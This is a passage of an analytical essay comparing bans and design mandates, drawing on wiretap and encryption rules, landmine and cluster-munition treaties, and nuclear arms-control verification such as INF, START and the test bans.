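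Intruders can also use systems built for the police. In 2004 and 2005 unknown attackers used the wiretap functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about a hundred telephones, including the prime minister's. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American carriers. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. The White House later said the hackers had entered at least nine companies.

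The intrusions show that spies value wiretap systems, but they don't show that the 1994 law made the break-ins possible. Investigators traced much of the access to known flaws in network equipment, and the hackers could have stolen call records from a carrier with no wiretap system. Even so, in December 2024 the government's own cybersecurity agency, CISA, urged senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so a carrier has no readable messages to hand over.

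The requirement that carriers build in police access has also outlasted the requirement to secure it. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 law required carriers to secure their networks against intruders, but it withdrew the ruling that November under a new chairman.

### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 extends this kind of requirement to internet companies. It lets the Home Secretary send a company a "technical capability notice". *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that the notice does not itself authorise surveillance, but requires the company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, which can include removing encryption the company has applied. The company may not reveal the notice without the Home Secretary's permission.

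The Home Office gave Apple such a notice in January 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage service that keeps the encryption keys on customers' devices. Apple can't read the data of customers who turn it on, even under a court order. According to a later court filing, reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice would have given the government access to the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

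Apple responded by withdrawing the setting in Britain, and new users there could no longer turn it on from 21 February 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Data Encryption Changes in the UK Explained* (2025). For these users, Apple holds the keys to device backups, photos, notes and several other kinds of data, and can decrypt them when it receives a warrant. Apple said 15 other categories of iCloud data would stay end-to-end encrypted by default. It also said it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple appears to have in effect complied by removing the setting.

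Apple could not switch the setting off for existing users, because only their devices held the keys, so it said it would give them time to disable it themselves. In November 2026 the setting was still unavailable to Britons who had not turned it on before the withdrawal.

The worldwide demand also met resistance from Washington. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued another order in September. This one concerned users in Britain, according to Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026). The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a second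 in July 2026.

For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. iPhone users in Britain could see that the setting had gone, but they had no official confirmation of the demand behind it. Such secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company has obeyed a rule, or whether the rule is justified. Three judges of the tribunal, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the government's position on 19 November and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. They have not yet decided whether it was lawful, and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

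The government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and that online data should be no different. Careful criminals can still encrypt files with free software before uploading them, but not every criminal is careful. Martin notes that officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew that one gave the police access. If they were right, an access mandate can catch many suspects because most people keep the settings they are given, which is also why the export ban weakened so much foreign traffic.

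### Scanning messages in Europe

The European Commission's 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse would have extended scanning to end-to-end encrypted messages. A company can't read these in transit, so software on the user's phone would have had to check each message before encrypting it, a method called client-side scanning. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament rejected this, as did the member states after years of negotiation.

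The EU has meanwhile kept a temporary rule that permits companies to scan chats but doesn't require it. The current version lasts until April 2028 and exempts encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, scan under this rule.

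Negotiators hope to agree on a permanent law on 8 December 2026. By late November they had provisionally left encrypted content out of it, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). But on 1 December a proposal leaked from the Irish government, which currently chairs the member states' side of the talks. It would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Reuter (2026) reports the German Bar Association's warning that this could lead to client-side scanning. Parliament's negotiators want mandatory searches, but only of particular suspects and with a judge's approval.

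If the EU ever required client-side scanning, a regulator could test an app by sending a harmless file that the scanner should flag, as researchers did when they placed test orders with DNA suppliers. The test would cover only the version the company distributes. Signal publishes its source code, so a programmer could remove the scanner and offer the altered app to others.

### Who the rules reached

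Companies that object to a mandate can also leave. In 2023, when Britain's Parliament was considering a law that could require scanning, Signal said it would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption, and WhatsApp said it would accept being blocked. Parliament passed the law, but the government said the regulator could order such scanning only once it was technically feasible. Signal, a non-profit based in the United States, had little to lose in Britain. Apple has shops, staff and millions of customers there, and it gave up one feature to keep the rest of its business.

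For software that is easy to copy, the choice between a ban and a mandate mattered less than who supplied the software. Netscape obeyed the export ban and the telephone carriers obeyed the wiretap law because the government could easily find them, test their products and damage their business. But a person with a copy of PGP could send it abroad despite the ban, and can still use it today without giving the police a key. A government has a better chance of controlling individuals if they need something they cannot copy, such as the advanced AI chips whose export the United States now restricts.

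## Landmines and cluster munitions: design requirements and bans on the same weapons

Governments agreed on a design standard for landmines in May 1996 and a ban in December 1997. They faced the same choice over cluster munitions ten years later. These cases come closest to a controlled comparison because both kinds of rule covered the same weapons. But the comparison is imperfect because states chose which rules to join, and many that expected to need the weapons stayed out of the bans.

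### The 1996 design standard

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes close, and it can remain live for decades after a war. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, belongs to a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. It is a safety mandate because it lets armies use anti-personnel mines that meet technical rules.

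Some mines are almost entirely plastic, so a metal detector can miss them. The protocol requires every anti-personnel mine to give a detector signal at least as strong as that from eight grams of iron in a single lump. Makers must build the necessary metal into mines produced after 1 January 1997. Armies may attach it to older mines before laying them, as long as it does not come off easily.

Other rules limit how long a mine stays dangerous. When aircraft or artillery scatter mines, no more than 10 percent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it inert, such as a battery that runs down, and no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If 10 percent fail to destroy themselves, the backup has to disable 99 percent of those.

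Mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet these time limits only outside fenced and marked areas. Inside such an area, an army may use mines that last indefinitely if its soldiers keep civilians out and clear the mines before leaving. If the enemy drives the army away, these duties lapse until it returns, so a retreating army can lawfully leave long-lived mines behind.

States could also postpone complying with some of the rules for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in December 1998. China, Pakistan and Russia were among those that did.

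### What an inspector would need

An inspector can check the metal rule with only one mine, an ordinary detector and an eight-gram piece of iron for comparison. New mines must also carry their country of origin, date of production and a serial or lot number. These markings help to identify the maker, though not necessarily the army that laid the mines.

The time limits are much harder to check, because an inspector would have to activate a large batch of mines, wait up to four months and count those still active. *M85*, a study of cluster munitions (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), gives a formula for how many items an inspector must test to show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below a limit, and the same formula can be applied to mines.

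| Limit to be shown | Items needed if none fails | Items needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mines that fail to self-destruct within 30 days: 10 percent | 29 | 46 |
| Bomblets that fail to explode: 1 percent | 299 | 473 |
| Mines still working after 120 days: 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A government would therefore have to give up about 3,000 mines of a single model for the 120-day test. An inspector could use fewer by testing the self-destruct device and the backup separately, but the result would be valid only if the two fail independently, and cold weather or poor storage might affect both.

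Battlefield evidence doesn't help much either. If a deminer finds a working mine five months after an army scattered it, that mine could be the one in a thousand that the protocol tolerates. To prove a breach, the deminer would need to know how many mines the army scattered. For a hand-laid mine, the deminer would need to show that it lay outside a guarded fence, and any fence may have disappeared since. The army has to record what it laid and where, but it is allowed to withhold those records from the enemy while either side has troops in the other's territory.

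The protocol has no inspectors. Its members meet once a year, report on their own conduct and promise to consult each other about problems.

### The 1997 ban

Many campaigners and governments thought these rules were far too weak. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the negotiations required consensus, so the states that relied most on mines could block anything stricter. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those states by inviting any willing government to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a complete ban, and 122 did.

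The Mine Ban Treaty, formally the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, forbids its members to use, make, store or pass on anti-personnel mines in any circumstances. They must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, although they can ask for more time for clearance. They cannot exempt themselves from any part of the treaty. The ban is the kind of all-or-nothing limit that Schelling thought easiest to keep.

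The drafters of the ban still had to define the weapon. Amended Protocol II covers mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The ban's drafters dropped the word "primarily" so that makers could not claim a mine had some other main purpose, much as magnet sellers had relabelled their toys. The ban excludes mines designed for vehicles and those that a soldier sets off by remote control. Members may also keep some anti-personnel mines for training, and 62 members do. Bangladesh and Finland each held more than 12,000 in 2025. A member may therefore lawfully store some anti-personnel mines, but any new use of one is a breach, even if the mine is fenced off or has a working timer.

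This treaty has no inspectorate either. Members must send the UN a yearly report on their stocks and minefields, though in recent years only about half have. They can ask one another for explanations and vote to send a fact-finding mission, but in the treaty's first 25 years they never sent one. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of private groups, does most of the monitoring. Its researchers compile official reports, casualty records, photographs and witness accounts into an annual survey, *Landmine Monitor*.

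### How the ban's breaches came to light

By late 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). This figure is based on what governments declared. Observers watched much of the destruction, but nobody had a right to search for undeclared mines.

Two members, Greece and Ukraine, still hold stockpiles that they were required to destroy by March 2008 and June 2010 respectively. Finding these breaches took almost no effort because both governments reported the mines they still had. But the treaty sets no penalty, and both breaches have continued for more than fifteen years. Greece began sending mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the work paused in 2025.

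The heaviest recorded use of anti-personnel mines is by states outside the ban. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, Russia and Myanmar used them extensively, and Iran and North Korea reportedly used them along their borders. Armed groups also laid mines in ten states that have joined the ban. Many of these groups make their own mines, and neither a ban on governments nor a standard for arms factories is likely to prevent that.

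When members are accused of laying mines, it can be hard to prove who laid them. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their disputed border. Cambodia, which still has many mines in the ground from earlier wars, denied it. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the 2026 survey found evidence of mine use in the area but could not confirm who was responsible.

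In 2022 rockets scattered small "petal" mines around Izium, a Ukrainian city that Russia then occupied. The mines lay in streets and gardens, where residents could see that somebody was using a banned weapon. Human rights investigators interviewed more than a hundred people before concluding that Ukrainian forces had apparently fired the rockets. In 2025 Landmine Monitor described "increasing indications" that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, though on an unclear scale, and in 2026 it concluded that Ukraine had used them.

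Under Amended Protocol II, investigators in Izium would have had the same trouble identifying who fired the rockets, and they would also have had to find out whether the mines had self-destruct devices and how reliably these worked. The ban's main advantage for an enforcer is that it makes the second inquiry unnecessary.

### The bomblet with a failure rate of one percent

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters many bomblets. Some do not explode when they land, and these duds can kill people years later, much as landmines do. In February 2007 Norway began talks on a treaty to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", and the participants disagreed about which munitions fit that description.

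Britain proposed banning only cluster munitions whose bomblets lacked a fail-safe device, such as a fuse that destroys the bomblet if it fails to explode on impact. Other governments wanted to add a maximum failure rate, perhaps 1 percent. Under either plan, the treaty would have been largely a safety mandate. Supporters often pointed to the M85, an Israeli-designed bomblet with a self-destruct fuse, which experts widely considered the most reliable bomblet available. According to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, manufacturers' tests had shown failure rates as low as 1 percent, and these results persuaded many countries, including Norway, to buy such bomblets.

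British commanders who fired more than 100,000 M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74 percent would fail. Norway had set itself a limit of 1 percent, and in 2006 its army tested whether its own M85s met it. The army fired 9,408 bomblets onto a gravel range fitted with sensors, and 104 did not explode, a rate of 1.11 percent. The rate was 0.92 percent with a weaker propellant charge and 1.47 percent with a stronger one, so whether the stock met the limit depended on the charge used.

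This was the largest test of cluster munitions that Norway had ever carried out, but it could not settle whether the M85s complied. If the true failure rate had been exactly 1 percent, the army would have expected about 94 duds, and chance alone would have produced 104 or more about one time in six. The measured rate was above the limit, but not by enough to prove that the stock's true rate was too.

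### What deminers found in Lebanon

Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon during its 2006 war with Hezbollah. King and colleagues set out to measure how many had failed to explode. The team consisted of a former British bomb-disposal officer, a scientist from Norway's defence research institute and an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid.

Israel had not released figures on what it fired or where. The team therefore searched sites, counted the duds and used shell remains and marks on the ground to estimate how many shells had landed. Each shell held 49 bomblets. At the three sites with enough evidence, the failure rates were at least 9.6 percent, 11.5 percent and 12.2 percent, roughly ten times the rate in the Norwegian tests. At another site the team could not count the shells, but a film showed about 20 duds in a square 50 metres across. At a failure rate of 1 percent, about 40 shells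 would have had to hit that small area to leave so many duds.

The sample was small and not random. The team chose sites where people had reported unexploded bomblets, so it would have missed any strike that left none. Another clearance group estimated a failure rate of only 1.5 to 3 percent at a different site, though it had not searched the area fully and expected to find more unexploded bomblets. The bomblets in Lebanon were about sixteen years old, roughly twice the age of those in the Norwegian tests.

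Other factors lowered the estimates. The team left out shells that had failed to open properly, including three at one site that accounted for 43 duds. Most of the ground was hard, and the Israeli crews were under little stress and had well-kept ammunition. Even if the choice of sites raised the figures considerably, it is unlikely to explain the difference between 1 percent and 10 percent.

### Why a failure rate could not be the rule

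The Norwegian test had provided very little evidence about the self-destruct device, which was supposed to make the M85 acceptable. On hard gravel nearly all the bomblets exploded on impact, so only 35 of the devices had to operate, and nine of those failed. Without any self-destruct devices, the failure rate would have been 1.38 percent instead of 1.11. As in the Volkswagen case, the test gave a misleading picture of normal use, though here no cheating was needed.

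More realistic tests would have been slow and dangerous, because testers would have had to fire thousands of bomblets into mud, snow or dense vegetation and then find every dud. Experts at a Red Cross meeting in April 2007 had already remarked that the weapons were rarely tested in battlefield conditions (ICRC, *Report of the Expert Meeting*, 2007).

Governments could also change what they counted as a failure. A German draft would have applied the 1 percent limit only to "dangerous" duds, meaning those with an armed fuse. Only nine of Norway's 104 duds were armed, so that definition would have lowered the failure rate from 1.11 percent to about 0.1 percent. Norwegian scientists then put the supposedly harmless duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling. Of 93 unarmed M85 duds, 18 exploded, although the institute that designed the experiment had expected none to.

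King and colleagues concluded that under a maximum failure rate there would be "no way to accurately assess compliance", and that each government and manufacturer would judge its own weapons. They were not neutral, since Norwegian People's Aid was campaigning for a broad ban and the Norwegian government, which paid for the study, already opposed an exemption for the M85. But their argument about verification does not depend on the M85's exact failure rate in Lebanon, because a treaty body would have needed large and expensive tests even if the weapon had performed as its makers claimed.

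The study appeared a few months before the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted there, sets no permitted failure rate, and Britain agreed during the talks to give up its M85s. The study probably helped, since it undermined the best example that supporters of an exemption had. Its influence is hard to separate from the war's, which had left perhaps a million duds of all types in southern Lebanon. Negotiators could also see that a 1 percent standard would have been less effective than it sounded, because about 40,000 duds would have remained even if only 1 percent of the roughly four million bomblets had failed.

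### The designs that the 2008 ban allows

The convention still permits some weapons that release explosive submunitions. GICHD's *Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), from a Geneva centre that advises on demining, reprints the text. A weapon escapes the ban only if it meets every one of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
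- Each is designed to detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

An inspector with one shell and its technical drawings could check nearly all of this by counting, weighing and looking. The ban therefore contains a small safety mandate, which covers features an inspector can see rather than how often they work. These shells are too expensive to fire in the numbers needed to measure their reliability. A government can therefore keep an unreliable weapon as long as the weapon has the right parts. The limit on submunitions per shell reduces the risk, since one shell can leave at most nine duds.

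By the end of 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained about 179 million submunitions. Campaigners have recorded no use by a member since 2008. But states outside the convention, including Russia and Ukraine, have used cluster munitions heavily. According to MAG (2026), another mine-clearance charity, cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before.

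The United States tried the reliability standard as national policy. In 2008 the Pentagon said that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017 it dropped the deadline because it did not have enough replacements. In 2023 the United States sent older cluster shells to Ukraine, saying that no more than 2.35 percent of the bomblets would fail to explode, but it did not publish the tests. Outsiders had no good way to check either figure.

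### The states that left

The bans have proved vulnerable when members feel threatened. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the cluster munitions convention, and in March 2025 it became the first state to do so. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release*, which accompanied a new edition of the M85 study, again rejected claims that a bomblet could achieve a 1 percent failure rate in combat.

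Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then became the first countries to leave the Mine Ban Treaty (MAG, *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, 2026). Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five are close to Russia, which never joined the treaty, and they cited the security situation in their region. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined at about the same time, leaving the treaty with 162 members.

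These withdrawals complied with the treaty, since each country gave the required six months' notice, and the others knew which states were no longer bound. After leaving, governments that had destroyed their stocks would have to buy or make new mines. Finland alone had destroyed about a million. A state that had secretly kept its mines could have used them much sooner.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal announced during an armed conflict does not take effect until the conflict ends. In July 2025 it instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Landmine Monitor calls this unlawful, and Global Rift reports that Canada and the UN also say the treaty does not allow it. Other members have objected, but few want to punish a country that Russia has invaded and that faces Russian mines itself. Their sympathy makes it harder to answer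 Iklé's question about what to do after detecting a violation.

American deliveries to Ukraine show that a weapon can meet a design requirement and still violate a ban. In late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines, and officials stressed that the mines needed a battery and would become inert within about two weeks. Such mines can satisfy Amended Protocol II, which binds both countries. But Ukraine had joined the ban and the United States had not, so Ukraine violated it by accepting the mines, regardless of how soon they would become inert.

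### A rule to check or a rule to join

More than a hundred states have accepted Amended Protocol II, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. None of those five has joined either ban, so the mandate covers many weapons that the mine ban does not. Russia alone is thought to hold about 26 million anti-personnel mines, nearly half as many as the mine ban's members have destroyed in total.

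The protocol attracted these states partly because it required so little of them, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted. A state with long-lived mines could postpone compliance for nine years and then keep using the mines in fenced areas. It is also hard to tell how well members have complied with the protocol, since nobody monitors it as thoroughly as campaigners monitor the ban, and a short list of known breaches may only reflect that lack of scrutiny.

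The ban has also influenced some states outside it. Landmine Monitor lists twelve countries that have not renounced making anti-personnel mines, but only four appear to be actively producing or developing them. The United States, though not a member, had a moratorium on exporting them from 1992 until its deliveries to Ukraine. That moratorium began before the ban, so the treaty cannot explain all of this restraint. Neither Russia nor Myanmar has refrained from using the mines in war.

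In principle, states can adopt both rules, with a mandate for those that refuse the ban. States tried this with cluster munitions in 2011. A draft protocol published by the United Nations would have prohibited older models and exempted designs listed in a technical annex. The United States said the draft would have immediately outlawed more than two million of its cluster munitions. About fifty states, most of which had joined the 2008 ban, opposed the draft because they thought it would make the remaining weapons seem acceptable, and the talks collapsed.

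Landmines are already subject to both a ban and design requirements, and the five states that left the ban are still bound by the requirements in Amended Protocol II. The protocol allows them to lay long-lasting mines along their borders if they fence, mark and guard the minefields. A visitor could check the fences from outside, but other governments would have to rely on the five states' own statements about whether any mines they scatter would destroy themselves on time.

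## Missiles and nuclear tests: eliminating a class or limiting it

Under the landmine treaties, governments are expected to rely on each other's statements, but they have rarely been willing to do so for nuclear weapons. Their nuclear agreements have mostly either banned a whole class of missile or test, or limited the number or size allowed. Limits create an enforcement problem similar to that of safety mandates, because lawful and unlawful weapons can exist side by side. They are not themselves safety mandates, though, because they do not make the permitted weapons any safer.

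### Why zero looks easier to check

In November 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were finishing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which would eliminate their ground-launched medium-range missiles. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, argued that a total ban would be easier to police than a limit on numbers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification*.

Diplomats had already used this argument in the negotiations. Time reported that an earlier plan would have let each side keep 100 of the missiles outside Europe. Japan and China, which Soviet SS-20 missiles could reach from Asia, wanted none left anywhere. Edward Rowny, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, recalls in a memoir published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that both countries told Moscow that zero was easier to verify than a finite number. Both had their own reasons for making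 this argument, but it is correct as a matter of simple arithmetic.

Suppose a state secretly keeps 20 banned missiles, and its rival has a 5 percent chance of spotting each one. The rival has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one, and one clear sighting proves a breach. If the treaty instead allows 100 missiles and the state keeps 120, the rival will see six on average, and all six could be lawful. To prove a breach, the rival must count more than 100 missiles and be sure it has not counted a mobile one twice.

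*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), however, argues that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a state that hides five extra weapons gains little if it already has a hundred, but a great deal if it should have none. So although a ban makes each breach easier to prove, it may also require the enforcer to catch smaller breaches.

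The INF Treaty largely avoided this second problem. Both sides kept thousands of long-range warheads that could hit the same targets, so a few hidden SS-20s would have made little military difference. The treaty was therefore an unusually favourable case for a ban.

### Inspecting the INF missiles

By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Several rules in the treaty's text, published by the Reagan Library (1987), made a single sighting useful as evidence. Until the two sides destroyed the missiles, they could keep them only at listed sites or in transit, so a medium-range missile found anywhere else was a breach. A launch canister of the relevant type counted as a missile unless its owner proved otherwise, so inspectors did not have to show that it contained one.

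The ban was harder to check at Votkinsk, the Soviet factory that had made the SS-20. The factory still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that looked very similar but was allowed by the treaty, so American inspectors monitored it continuously. Maynard Glitman, the chief US negotiator, says in ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III Crossing the Finish Line* (2016), an oral history, that the inspectors could open a canister three or four times a year. Sampling experts thought this would probably catch a hidden SS-20. For the other canisters, the negotiators provided for an X-ray machine that nobody had yet built. It had to identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

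Inspectors were also limited to sites the two governments had agreed on. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, one of the banned types. The Soviet Union had supplied them before the treaty took effect, and had also sent some to Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Moscow said the missiles now belonged to the three countries, which the treaty did not bind. Finding a banned missile that another country owned was not enough to prove a Soviet breach.

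### Counting silos and warheads

The first ceilings were much easier to check than the INF ban. SALT I, a set of agreements signed in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Most land-based launchers were concrete silos, which satellites could photograph and count. The 1972 text on offensive weapons was a page and a half long, and the INF Treaty was about 200 pages. Shultz's argument holds when both rules cover the same weapons, but a ceiling on large, fixed objects can be easier to check than a ban on small, mobile ones.

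Like California's plastic bag rules, SALT I regulated what could be seen. It was easy to verify partly because it counted launchers instead of warheads. Both countries kept to the limit but went on fitting several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew.

START I, signed in 1991, was the first US-Soviet agreement to reduce strategic weapons rather than only limit them, according to Brookings (2016). It allowed each side 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules. In 1987, John Rhinelander, a legal adviser in the 1972 talks, had warned that trying to rule out a 6,001st warhead would make the procedures almost impossibly cumbersome. He suggested tacitly accepting small excesses as militarily unimportant. The verification protocol ran to 500 pages, according to Gottemoeller's *Looking Back* (2007). Gottemoeller, who later negotiated START's successor, agrees that a total global ban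 made the INF Treaty easier to verify.

START I also required each mobile missile to carry an identifying number. If an inspector had found a missile that wasn't on the other side's list, it would have been a breach even if the total was within the limit. Numbering therefore gives a numerical limit some of the advantages of a ban.

Warheads are harder to track because they sit inside the missiles. New START, signed in 2010, limited deployed warheads to 1,550, but inspectors could open only a few missiles a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In January 2025 the US State Department said Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit during 2024, but it could not establish whether this had happened. The treaty expired in February 2026.

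### A missile on public display

The INF ban covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres but left the same missiles legal on ships and aircraft. This definition had a weakness that took twenty years to matter. Inspectors could recognise the types that the treaty listed by name, such as the SS-20, but somebody had to find out how far any new type could fly.

The treaty defined the range of a new ballistic missile, which coasts through most of its flight, as the greatest distance it flew in any test. For a cruise missile, which flies like an aircraft, range was the distance it could cover before running out of fuel. Neither distance can be determined by looking at the missile, so the two sides relied on monitoring test flights with satellites, radar and other intelligence equipment. *The INF Quandary* (Tobey, Zolotarev and Kühn, 2019) describes this as a relatively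 objective and accurate way to measure range.

Russia found a way round this method, according to US intelligence. The treaty allowed tests from a fixed launcher at any range if the missile was not for use on land. ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia first flew a new cruise missile, the 9M729, well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could look lawful by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile, ground-launched missile of forbidden range.

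American officials noticed suspicious activity in 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and made a public accusation in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. They named the missile in late 2017 and explained the two kinds of test a year later. They probably delayed partly to protect intelligence sources. Coats said Russia kept demanding more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. To prove the violation, the Americans therefore had to reveal evidence that could expose those sources.

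A US official who raised the missile with the Russians more than twenty times between 2013 and 2016 writes in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) that they never acknowledged its existence. After Washington published the missile's name, Russia admitted that it existed but said it had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military officers. It said the missile was longer than the 9M728, a similar permitted missile, because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American officials did not attend. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that one of them had already said a static display could not verify the missile's range.

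A closer examination might have helped. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested letting American experts examine features such as fuel tank size, while protecting secrets unrelated to range. By January 2019, however, Washington was insisting that Russia destroy the missiles.

Russia had a similar complaint about the American missile-defence base in Romania. The base's launchers were based on a ship-based design that could fire cruise missiles. The United States said it had changed the software to prevent the launchers from doing so, but Tobey, a former US official, concedes that Russia had no independent way to check.

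The United States suspended its participation in February 2019 and left the treaty that August, more than ten years after its first suspicions. By then Russia had equipped several battalions with the missile. The US withdrawal also released Russia from the ban.

Regular inspections had ended in 2001, and the official writing in The Foreign Service Journal thinks this left the treaty vulnerable. But inspectors would have needed access to the new missile's factory or test site, and the treaty's permanent monitors in Russia had watched only the plant at Votkinsk. A limit on the number of missiles would not have settled the dispute either, because the two sides would still have disagreed over whether the 9M729 counted toward it. A ban on all ground-launched cruise missiles would have made the 9M729's range irrelevant, but it would also have required both countries to give up shorter-range missiles.

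### Three inspections or seven

Negotiating a ban on nuclear tests posed a different measurement problem. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections seemed necessary because earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither followed from the science. Inspections also offered opportunities for spying.

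The two sides did not resolve this difference. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them without entering anyone's territory. It still allowed underground tests, and the two governments carried out hundreds more of them. Although the treaty was easy to verify, it did little to slow the development of weapons.

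In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Explosions that large were easy to detect, but each side also had to work out the yield, or energy released, of the other's tests. Seismologists estimate yield from the size of the seismic waves, which depends partly on the rock. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site transmitted waves better than the rock beneath the American site in Nevada, so the measured magnitude for the same yield was roughly 0.4 higher at the Soviet site.

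A tenfold increase in yield adds about 0.8 to the seismic magnitude, so an error of 0.4 changes the estimated yield by a factor of about three. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have estimated its yield at about 470 kilotons. During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit, but many seismologists thought the estimates did not allow enough for the difference in rock.

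In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site with instruments placed close to the bomb. A 1990 agreement gave both sides the right to take such measurements of the larger tests. The 150-kiloton treaty took effect that December, after the two sides had spent sixteen years settling how to interpret readings from distant seismographs.

Under a complete test ban, yield is irrelevant because any nuclear explosion is a breach, but very small explosions are hard to detect. A state might also muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Daley describes how opponents of a ban emphasized this possibility, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other evidence.

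The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations measure vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. An international group of scientists had already spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the system. Most of the stations now operate, and the network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which probably released less than a kiloton.

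The treaty has never taken effect, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Until it takes effect, nobody can demand the on-site inspections it provides for. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably carrying out tests with very small nuclear yields, which Russia denied. Such tests may be too small for distant sensors to identify. The ban is therefore easy to verify for explosions large enough to matter most, while the 150-kiloton limit was hardest to verify for tests just above it.

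### What else the inspectors would see

The dispute over three or seven inspections was partly about spying, and the same worry nearly stopped the INF Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. Glitman recalls a White House official joking that Moscow could demand to search a breakfast-cereal factory. The more serious concern was that Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and industrial processes. The final treaty required much less access.

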